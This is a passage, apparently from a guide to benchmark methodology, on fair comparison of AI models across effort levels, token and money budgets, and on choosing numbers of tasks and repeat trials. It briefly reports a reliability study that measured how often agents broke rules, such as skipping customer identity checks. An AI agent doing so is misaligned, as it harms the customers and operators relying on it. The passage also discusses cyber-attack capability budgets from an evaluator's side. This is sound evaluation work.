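Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repeated the analysis on published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 programming tasks and four runs of each at every effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring levels, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 going from high to extra-high effort. Luck can still produce losses with four runs, because a task that the model solves a quarter of the time has a 22% chance of looking lost even if effort has no effect. The researchers found that losses occurred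 "at rates comparable to chance" and don't claim that higher effort made the model worse at those tasks.

As something close to a control, Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 on each of the 30 AIME problems five times with effort set to high and five times with effort left blank, which also means high according to the documentation. The totals were nearly identical, at 139 and 137 correct out of 150. Yet on one problem, the model answered correctly at least once with the explicit setting and gave the same wrong answer all five times with the blank setting. An evaluator who believed these were different effort levels might have concluded that the model could solve that problem at only one of them.

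Chance also matters for the remedy that Sun and colleagues suggest, which is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a reliable check shows that the first attempt failed. This did at least as well as the highest effort alone for every model and benchmark, as it had to, because their calculation counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. A fairer comparison gives both strategies a second attempt. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% of tasks with a low-effort attempt followed by an extra-high one, and 79.9% with two extra-high attempts. Starting at low effort cut the cost per task from $6.04 to $3.80 but didn't improve the score.

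Some score declines at higher reasoning effort are too large to be chance. On *CaveBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 43 of 200 questions (21.5%) completely right at medium effort and 16 (8.0%) at high, a drop that would be very unlikely if effort had made no difference. The cause is less clear. Average reasoning rose only from about 5,300 to 5,800 tokens, so much longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. An evaluator who saw this should check the logs for answers that the output limit had cut off, as happened to the same model in Potash's game.

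*Argo-Bench* reports both small declines and large gains as reasoning effort increases. Several models lost up to two points at one step up in effort, which Tomitsuka and colleagues attribute to noise, since they ran each task once. They also suggest that such losses could be real, because longer reasoning fills the context window sooner. All 65 runs that ran out of space came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. The GPT-6 models and most of the Claude models improved at every step. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both averaged 19.5 points at low effort, so an evaluator who tested only that level would have called them equal. At extra-high effort, Sonnet 5.5 scored 51.8 and GPT-6 Sol scored 36.8.

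## Choosing effort levels and budgets for a fair comparison

Claude Sonnet 5.5 either tied with GPT-6 Sol on *Argo-Bench* or beat it, depending on the effort level, even though both models always had the same setting. To compare models fairly, an evaluator has to decide whether to give them the same effort label, number of tokens, amount of money or amount of time, or to run each at its maximum setting. These choices can produce different winners.

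In the following invented example, models A and B attempt the same tasks at each of three token budgets. A costs $10 per million tokens and B costs $25. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model uses its whole budget on every task, and input and output tokens have the same price.

| Tokens per task | A's score | A's cost per task | B's score | B's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 52% | $0.50 | 48% | $1.25 |
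| 200,000 | 61% | $2.00 | 62% | $5.00 |
| 800,000 | 66% | $8.00 | 74% | $20.00 |

With equal tokens, A leads by 4 points at 50,000, but B leads by 1 point at 200,000 and by 8 at 800,000. Now suppose that each model can spend $2 per task. A gets 200,000 tokens and scores 61%. B gets only 80,000 tokens, a budget nobody tested, so the evaluator has to estimate its score from the two nearest results. Scores often rise by similar amounts each time the budget doubles, so the estimate uses a logarithmic scale:

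48 + (62 − 48) × log(80,000 / 50,000) / log(200,000 / 50,000) ≈ 52.7.

Model A leads by about 8 points at $2 per task, but at $8 the models are practically tied at 66%. Either company could truthfully claim an 8-point lead.

### Matching effort labels or maximum settings

Comparing models at the same effort label shows what a customer gets by choosing, say, "high" for both, but it favours the developer whose "high" allows more reasoning.

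*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the probability that biological hypotheses were true, with both models at high effort and a budget of 24,000 tokens. Opus 5 was slightly better at ranking supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, scoring 0.752 against 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a small gap could come from the models or from what each developer means by "high". That would matter to a reader using the two scores to choose a model, but it hardly affects the paper's main finding about them, that neither forecast significantly better than answering 50% every time.

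McFadyen and colleagues treated extra-high effort on Anthropic's models and high effort on OpenAI's as the same level. Their cap on reasoning tokens per call limits the difference between the settings, but the pairing is still a judgement.

Running every model at its maximum setting shows the best performance customers can get from the standard options. But it favours developers who offer a very expensive top level, and a developer could move up the ranking by adding a higher level to an unchanged model. The maximum may also not be the best setting, as Kimi K3's lower score at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench suggests. Choosing each model's best setting on the tuning tasks and reporting its cost is safer. If A and B both use 800,000 tokens at their best settings, B leads by 8 points but costs two and a half times as much per task.

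### Matching tokens

Equal token budgets show which model does more with the same number of tokens. Evaluators don't need a price list, and they can repeat the comparison years later. But equal token budgets favour models with expensive tokens, because they ignore price. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same number of tokens and each wrote about 2 million, but Haiku cost $11.02 and Opus $56.62.

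The same question can also have different token counts on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, because each developer has its own tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and some services add formatting to the prompt. Suppose model B's tokeniser produces 25% more tokens than model A's from the same text. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, model B can process only as much text as model A could with 160,000. An evaluator can estimate this difference by running a sample of prompts and answers through both tokenisers.

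Equal token counts also do not mean equal computing work. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for studying efficiency across languages, treats tokens as a measure of workload rather than of computing power. Reading a prompt and writing an answer use hardware differently, and the time and energy needed also depend on how the provider groups requests.

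Many evaluators match tokens by giving every model the same cap, which can distort results badly if the cap is too small. Some set the cap by what they can afford. *PluraMath* (2026), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, limits each reasoning trace to 2,000 output tokens to keep the bill predictable. With 500 problems, that makes 1 million tokens per language, so the cost for each language equals the model's price per million. But GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort averaged well over 2,000 tokens on *CaveBench*, and a model that reasons at that length would often reach the cap before finishing.

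Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, set the same limits for 23 models so that their results would be comparable. Each answer could take at most 120 seconds and 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, and answers that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at high effort, which let them use up to 80% of the token limit, or about 1,640 tokens, for reasoning. The average score was 25.0% on small Sudoku puzzles and 27.2% on counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits.

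Belotti and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to the difficulty of multi-step puzzles and known weaknesses in counting. They may be right, since GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus within the limits. But a model that needed 3,000 tokens would have failed however well it reasoned. Counting the answers that exceeded the limits would help show how much the limits lowered the scores.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by first running a few tasks with a very loose cap, then setting the final cap well above the length of the longest useful answers. The cross-language study's plan also reserves a fixed number of tokens for the answer, so a model that uses up its reasoning budget can still reply.

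### Matching money or time

Comparing models at equal spending suits buyers. *Controllably Efficient Language Models* (2025) argues that quality at a given running cost is the right basis for comparison because that is what users ultimately care about. This comparison favours cheap models, including any that a developer sells at a loss to attract customers.

Price changes can alter the result even if the models stay the same. If B's price fell by half, $2 would buy it 160,000 tokens and a score of about 60%, cutting A's lead from 8 points to 1. Evaluators should therefore save the token counts and give the date of the price list, so readers can recalculate the costs. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) is a good example. It prices all its trials at DeepSeek's peak rates on 23 September 2026, ignores discounts for cached input and off-peak use, and calls the results standardized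 estimates rather than invoices. Ignoring discounts makes the trials easier to compare, but it can greatly overstate the real cost of agents, because they reread the same text at every step and much of that input may be cached.

Token charges may be only part of the cost. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) recommends including all expenses, such as the cost of any experiments an agent runs. METR also distinguishes between a fixed budget for each task and an average budget across tasks, which lets a system spend less on easy tasks and more on hard ones. A comparison is unfair if only one system can shift spending this way.

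An evaluator can fix a target score, rather than the amount spent, and compare the cost of reaching it. In the example, A reaches 62% for about $2.64 per task and B for $5. Only B reaches 70%, for about $12.60. This comparison is useful to a buyer with a minimum standard, but it yields no cost for a model that never reaches the target.

Giving each model equal time suits users with deadlines. It favours models on fast hardware and systems that divide the work among several agents. If B's provider processed tokens four times as fast as A's, B could use 800,000 tokens in the time A took to use 200,000, and it would lead by 13 points. But response times also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) warns that its recorded times reflect how many requests it sent at once and how it handled retries, so they don't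 measure the models' own speed. If the deadline matters, the evaluator should use the provider and settings that the user will have, and repeat the test at different times of day.

### Building a score-versus-budget curve

A score-versus-budget curve lets readers find the result for their own budget. The evaluator should plot one curve against tokens and another against money, because the models can change order at a different point on each. In the example, B overtakes A at about 150,000 tokens per task on the first curve and about $8 per task on the second.

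Each budget should be larger than the last by the same factor, such as two or four. The range should include the budget usually used in published results, the intended user's budget and at least one well above both. At least three budgets are needed to show whether the gains are shrinking.

One long run can often supply all the points, as it did for McFadyen and colleagues. This works if the start of a long trial resembles a trial with a small budget. METR points out that it may not, because an agent, like a person, may choose a different strategy if it expects to work for a day rather than a week. A model given 50,000 tokens for the login flaw might edit the code immediately, while one given 800,000 might read the whole project first and have nothing to submit after 50,000 tokens.

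In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a similar objection to METR's charts of cost against task length. The charts show what agents had achieved when cut off early, so they probably understate what the same agents could do when aiming for the smaller budget.

METR would ideally tell agents their budget and how they will be scored, though it says the size of the effect is unclear. An evaluator who follows this advice needs separate runs for each budget. Each effort level also needs separate runs, because the setting changes how the model works from the start. If only the finished work is graded, one long run can still cover several budgets, but only if the evaluator saves and grades intermediate versions, which can be expensive.

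Running A once on each task at all three budgets takes 1.05 million tokens per task, only 31% more than running it at the largest budget alone. Alternatively, the evaluator could rerun a sample of tasks at one of the smaller budgets, and use the long run for the rest of the curve if the two give similar results at that budget.

### Recognising a plateau and extrapolating

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the curve is flat, the evaluator needs to find out why, and can start by checking how the trials ended.

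In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench trials ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might have helped. No HealthBench trial ran out of tokens, because the harness ended every one after the model kept repeating its answer. HealthBench's curve was flat up to 10 million tokens, but no trial used that many, so the curve can't show what a model would achieve with 10 million tokens of varied work.

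Models can also level off for opposite reasons. On the simulated attack The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the milestones. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising. This is a better test than the average score alone, which can also rise when a model solves the same tasks more reliably.

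Evaluators who can't test at a very large budget may want to extrapolate from smaller ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. But a straight line can overestimate scores at larger budgets. In the example, a line through the scores at 50,000 and 200,000 tokens predicts 70% for A and 76% for B at 800,000, but the actual scores are 66% and 74%. Any rising line will also eventually predict scores above 100%, which are impossible.

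The uncertainty grows quickly beyond the tested range. Extending the last part of B's curve gives 86% at 3.2 million tokens. If B had one trial on each of 100 tasks, the standard error of this forecast would be about 6 points, compared with 4.4 for the measured score of 74%. The forecast is less certain because it relies heavily on the 12 tasks that B solved only with the largest budget. Even if the curve does continue in a straight line, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 98%.

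A good report would give the measured score, the forecast, its interval and the assumed shape of the curve. It would also show how well results at smaller budgets predicted the result at the largest budget tested. To estimate the interval for a more complicated curve, the evaluator can resample the tasks and trials repeatedly and refit the curve each time. AISI uses 1,000 such resamples for its time horizons. Whether results at smaller budgets can reliably predict results at larger ones is still an open question.

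### Whether high effort inflates a score

A company that can spend only $2 per task would get about 53% from B, so B's 74% may look inflated to it. But Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, that performance increasingly depends on the computing power a model uses while working on a task, and that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. On this view, B's 74% reflects a real ability that costs $20 per task to use.

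The philosopher Toby Ord is more concerned about the price. He points out that hiring a programmer for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task, whereas the AI agents on METR's chart all show diminishing returns and eventually stop improving. The last improvements in an agent's score may therefore cost much more than the earlier ones. In the example, going from 200,000 to 800,000 tokens costs $120 per additional task solved for A and $125 for B.

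Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending on AI can rise. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more computing power relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second makes AI more expensive compared with human labor.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...* tests this with METR's data. Across successive leading models, AI costs did not rise relative to human costs at the task length where each model succeeded half the time. Even when AI spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. The cost ratios include only successful trials, so at a 50% success rate the real cost per success could be about twice as high, which under the cap is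 at most about 1/16 of the human cost.

This is good evidence that extra spending doesn't explain most of the progress on METR's tasks, but it doesn't justify withholding the budget used for a particular score. A high-effort score is misleading if readers will assume a lower-effort setting, or if it appears beside a rival's score from a much smaller budget. Publishing the budget fixes the first problem, but the second requires comparing the models at matched budgets.

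Even with full disclosure, a score may describe something nobody would buy. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. If a person would reliably do one of B's tasks for $15, few buyers would pay B $20 for a 74% chance of success. B could be a bargain if a person would charge $500 and the buyer can cheaply identify the failures. Someone planning a lucrative crime might pay much more than an ordinary customer, so a lack of commercial value is a poor reason to dismiss a dangerous result.

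### Brown's proposals and budgets for safety thresholds

Brown proposes evaluating models by plotting their performance against computing power, and updating benchmarks and preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic use at high budgets. A preparedness framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards.

Under this approach, a laboratory would report a new model's scores across the full range of budgets, including the cheap settings that most customers use. A leaderboard would rank models separately at several stated budgets instead of ranking a $2 result against a $20 one. A safety threshold would specify a budget, because a model that can't break into a company's network for $10 might be able to for $1,000.

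AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. For a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the right budget is what the attacker of concern could afford, including repeated attempts. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average, so an attacker with $10,000 could make about 1,000 attempts. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Real attempts may all fail for the same reason, so the true chance could be much lower. Small budgets need testing too, since a dangerous ability that costs $1 to use is available to many more people. Token prices may fall after a model's release, so the budget should allow for what an attacker could afford later.

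AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per solved task. On hard tasks, this cost is high at small budgets, because almost every trial fails, and rises again at very large ones, because trials that won't succeed run for longer. This method is sensible for estimating whether an attack is economical, but it can miss abilities that need more tokens. A's cost per solved task is $0.96 at 50,000 tokens and $12.12 at 800,000, so this method would select the smallest budget, where A scores 14 points below its best.

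The main objection to testing many budgets is the expense. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are squeezing safety evaluators, and that some also get much less time with models before release. Limited money can also make a comparison uneven. *PluraMath*, for example, tested three prompt designs on its cheaper models but only one on the most expensive. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses cost about $357,000 in total, with only one run for each score.

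The objection is strongest against testing every effort level, because each level requires a new run. Testing more token budgets is much cheaper, since one long run may provide results for all of them. At $10 per run, testing 70 tasks five times each would cost about $3,500 per model, which many organizations can afford. A small evaluator could test one or two effort settings with a large token limit and still publish a useful curve. Even that may be impossible on benchmarks as expensive as ARC-AGI-3, or with only a few days before a release. The evaluator should then report the score as a result for one budget and make no claims about larger ones.

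### Recommended choices for each purpose

Matching effort labels is rarely the best choice, but the label is still worth reporting so that others can repeat the test.

| Purpose | What to match | Budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Money and tokens, in separate comparisons, using the effort setting that suits each model best | From the cheapest useful budget to well above the usual published one | Both curves and the points where the order changes |
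| Finding the most a model can do | The resources of the user of concern | As much as that user could spend, including retries | The highest score, as a lower bound if the curve is still rising |
| Predicting results for a particular user | Money per task, within the user's deadline | What the user would pay | The share of tasks solved within both limits, and the cost per solved task |
| Tracking progress over time | Tokens, over the same wide range each time | The original budget and at least one much larger | A separate trend for each budget, with the prices on each date |

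To track progress, evaluators may have to keep an old budget even when it has become too small to show what new models can do. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track hacking ability, so that new results remain comparable with old ones. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks. A smaller budget would separate the newest models again, but it would mainly measure how efficiently they use tokens. AISI needs longer tasks and larger budgets to find the limits of their abilities.

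## Deciding how many tasks and repeat runs to pay for

Once an evaluator has set a budget for each trial, the total cost depends on how many trials they run. They need to pay for enough trials that the top ranking is unlikely to be due to luck, but not for more precision than the comparison requires.

### What an evaluation costs

The cost of testing one model is

C = N × K × (new × p₁ + cached × p₂ + output × p₃) + G + M,

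where N is the number of tasks and K is the number of trials per task. The terms in brackets are the average tokens per trial of new input, cached input and output (including reasoning), each multiplied by its price per token. G is the cost of grading, which may mean paying for a second language model, and M is the cost of the machines the agent works on.

In the 20-step version of the login example, the model wrote 60,000 tokens and reread 570,000. If new input costs $2 per million tokens, cached input $0.20 and output $10, a trial costs $1.74 without caching. If the provider charges the cached price for everything the model has already read once, 513,000 of the reread tokens qualify and the trial costs $0.82. Running 100 such tasks five times each would cost $870 without caching or $408 with it, not counting grading and machines.

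Cache hit rates vary, so the bill for one run may not be typical. Artificial Analysis estimates cost by combining the provider's token counts with live measurements of how often a model's requests hit the cache. This estimate is closer to what a typical customer would pay than to Artificial Analysis's own bill.

Cost per solved task is total spending on all trials divided by the number of tasks solved, so it includes the money spent on failures. With repeat trials, the evaluator has to specify what counts as solved. Suppose grading and machines bring the $408 bill to $483, and 300 of the 500 trials succeed. Each success costs $1.61, which is what a user who tries each task once should expect to pay per solved task. If the model solved 80 of the 100 tasks at least once, the cost per solved task is $6.04 for someone who always buys five attempts and can recognise a successful one. Averaging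 the cost of successful trials alone would usually give too low a figure, since Sun and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which failed attempts cost more than successful ones.

None of these figures includes people's time. Suppose checking each fix takes $10 of a programmer's time. A model that costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.60 per solved task without checking and $21.60 with it. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time costs $2.86 without checking but $17.14 with it, which makes it the cheaper of the two once checking is included. Sun and colleagues added the cost of waiting, at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total at every setting they compared. This calculation assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, which is unlikely for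 long jobs.

The number of trials in a benchmark is a poor guide to its cost. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks and takes 6,252 trials per model. Nearly half of these are short questions from AA-Omniscience, which determines 15% of the score. AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, also counts for 15% but has only 91 trials, each of which can run to 500 turns.

The cost per trial varies just as widely among the projects described earlier. The large harness comparison by Shi and colleagues averaged roughly $1 per trial, and AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each. ARC Prize paid an average of about $30,000 for each full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

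### Whether evaluations are getting cheaper

Two studies from September 2026 seemed to disagree about whether AI work was getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarised Epoch AI's research on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

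How fast costs fall depends on the subject and on how long ago models first reached the score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The decline was fastest when models had just reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Contamination may exaggerate the trend, because a cheap model released after a benchmark may have trained on its questions. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

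The apparent disagreement came from the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu has since withdrawn the finding because the data can't support it. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied that measurement to every earlier month. One method of calculating the trend gives a rise of 0.79 a year in logarithms and another gives a fall of 0.48, but neither differs significantly from zero. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that provided Epoch AI's cheapest routes, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

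Zhu's results on the price per token are firmer and more useful for planning an evaluation. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from a model of fixed quality fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Nearly all the drop in price at fixed quality came from better models being released at prices similar to the old ones.

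An evaluator who only needs last year's level of performance, such as for a grader model, can expect to pay much less this year. But rerunning last year's model will cost almost the same as before, and testing this year's best models may cost more, because their tokens are no cheaper on average and harder tasks use more of them. Dividing last year's evaluation budget by 13 would leave far too little for either.

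### Chance in the tasks and chance in the trials

A score varies by chance for two reasons. Another set of similar tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same model might do better or worse on a second attempt at the same task. If B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between trials of one task, the standard error of an average score is

√[(B + W/K) / N].

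More tasks reduce both kinds of error, while more trials per task reduce only the second. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks, with B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. With 100 tasks and one trial of each, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. Running five trials of each task would cut it only to 4.2. For the same money, running 500 tasks once each would cut it to 2.2.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator wants to know about tasks beyond the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

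Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, so the choice of questions adds no error. The standard error in the example is then √[W / (N × K)], or 2.8 points with one trial per task and 1.3 with five. The ordinary formula gives 4.9, which is too large for benchmark accuracy. The smaller figures are too small to support a claim that one model is better at science in general, because they leave out the error from the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

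Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the probability p that model i answers question j correctly follows

log[p / (1 − p)] = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates their spread from the answers. This lets an evaluator separate hard questions from unlucky attempts.

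The team tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The method produced accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, often with narrower intervals. It also revealed differences between tests with similar average scores. Models scored about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent across repeat attempts, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator with money left over should therefore add questions to the table test, whereas repeat trials would help more on the logic test.

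Narrower intervals require extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a question is equally difficult for every model, apart from differences in overall ability. All estimates of generalized accuracy also assume that the benchmark is a fair sample of some larger population of questions. If its writers kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, it's hard to say what that population is, and no statistical model can fix this.

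### How many tasks a comparison needs

If two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them one task at a time. Both models tend to fail the hard tasks and solve the easy ones, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. If both solve a share p of the tasks and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference on one task is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The number of tasks needed to detect a difference of δ is

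N = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / δ².

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 5-point difference between models that solve about 60% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. A 5% risk of declaring a difference between equally good models makes z₁ 1.96. An 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference, known as 80% power, makes z₂ 0.84. The result is

N = 2.8² × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 750 tasks.

With 750 tasks, the models would disagree on about 180. The better model would win about 109 of these and the other about 71. If each model instead attempted its own random set of tasks, the evaluator would need about 1,500 tasks per model, which would cost twice as much.

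The next table gives the number of tasks for other differences, and the price of one trial per task for both models.

| Difference to detect | Tasks | Cost at $2 per task | Cost at $20 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,700 | $18,800 | $188,000 |
| 5 points | 750 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 points | 190 | $760 | $7,600 |
| 20 points | 47 | $188 | $1,880 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks, which quadruples the cost. Many agent benchmarks have far fewer than 750 tasks, and with 100 tasks the smallest difference this test could reliably detect is about 14 points. That may be enough for a company choosing between two coding assistants, since it can pick the cheaper one if the gap is smaller, but it isn't enough for a leaderboard that ranks models by tenths of a point.

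#### Repeat trials as a substitute for more tasks

Repeat trials help more in a paired comparison than they do with a single score, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks but none of the variation between runs. With the same B and W as before, run-to-run luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the difference. Repeats reduce that part:

| Trials per task | Tasks needed to detect 5 points | Trials per model | Cost for two models at $2 per trial |
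|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 750 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,750 | $7,000 |

Adding new tasks is cheaper than repeating runs if the tasks already exist. But writing and checking a good agent task can cost much more than running it, so five trials of 350 tasks may be the better plan. Even with unlimited repeats, the evaluator would need about 250 tasks in this example. If the claim is only about benchmark accuracy, about 500 trials per model would be enough, whether the evaluator runs 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times.

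#### Tasks that come in groups

The formula also assumes that every task provides independent evidence. Ten bugs from one software project may all depend on the same unusual code, so a model that understands it will do well on all ten. If the tasks come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many tasks. With ten tasks per project and a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many, or 2,100 instead of 750. For a paired comparison, r is the correlation between differences in the two models' results, which may be smaller than the correlation between the results themselves.

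Grouping related tasks reduces the information they provide, and the loss is greatest when the groups are large. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from just four workplace scenarios, with many shared files. If the correlation within a scenario were only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 29 independent tasks. An evaluator can account for this by calculating error bars from the variation between groups, though four groups are too few to do it well. Repeat runs of the same task also form a group. Artificial Analysis runs each of its 100 GDP.pdf tasks, which are questions about long documents, five times, and those 500 attempts shouldn't count as 500 tasks.

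### What averages, pass@k and majority votes measure

The average of several trials estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all k do. If a model has probability p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Majority voting scores only the model's most common answer.

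Suppose model X always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and fails the rest, while model Y has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Measure over five trials | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Majority vote | 60% | 68% |

Y is the better choice for someone who has a reliable automatic check and can keep trying, while X is better for someone who needs the same result every time. One trial per task can't distinguish them, but a second would, because Y's two results would differ on about 48 tasks and X's on none.

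Majority voting needs no answer key, but it works only if answers can match exactly, as in mathematics. Two correct patches for the login flaw might have no lines in common. Voting also lowers accuracy on tasks where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The 68% is based on the correct answer needing at least three of the five votes, so Y could do better if its wrong answers were all different.

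Pass@k rises with k, so a score can't be interpreted without the value of k. An evaluator can run more than k trials and calculate the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include at least one success. If three of ten trials succeed, that chance is 92% for k = 5. Artificial Analysis uses the average across runs for most of its benchmarks, which it calls pass@1. For AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, it uses pass^5.

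### Reliability as a separate result

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure, among other things, the difference between X and Y. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants with web browsing and files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others because of errors.

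Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets similar results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
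- Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Models improved most clearly at matching their confidence to their success and at breaking fewer rules.

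Rabanser and colleagues measure consistent outcomes by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's trials that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. This score partly depends on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. A model that averages 95% can't score below 0.81, while one that averages 60% can score as little as 0.04. Running only five trials per task can also inflate the score. A model with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but would score 0.2 on average.

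Neither problem undermines the finding that consistency remains modest. If anything, higher accuracy should have raised consistency automatically once models were solving most of the tasks. A bigger limitation is that the evaluation used only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and a single harness for each. Another harness might have made the same models more reliable.

Some of the same researchers wrote Princeton University's comment on the draft of NIST AI 800-2. They asked NIST to list reliability as a separate objective of evaluation, alongside capability. The draft presented the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they wanted repeat trials to be a basic requirement. They noted that NIST's framework for managing AI risk already names "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. They also asked for reports to show how results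 on each task vary from run to run. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its users can route those tasks to a person, but they can't do this when the failures are random.

The version of their own study described in the comment covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, or about 18 for each combination of model and benchmark. If every evaluation cost 18 times as much, most evaluators could afford far fewer tasks, and those trying to rank models would be worse off. The expense is easier to justify for an agent that will issue refunds with nobody checking. The researchers make a similar distinction, noting that 90% accuracy may be fine for an assistant whose work a person reviews but inadequate for an agent working alone.

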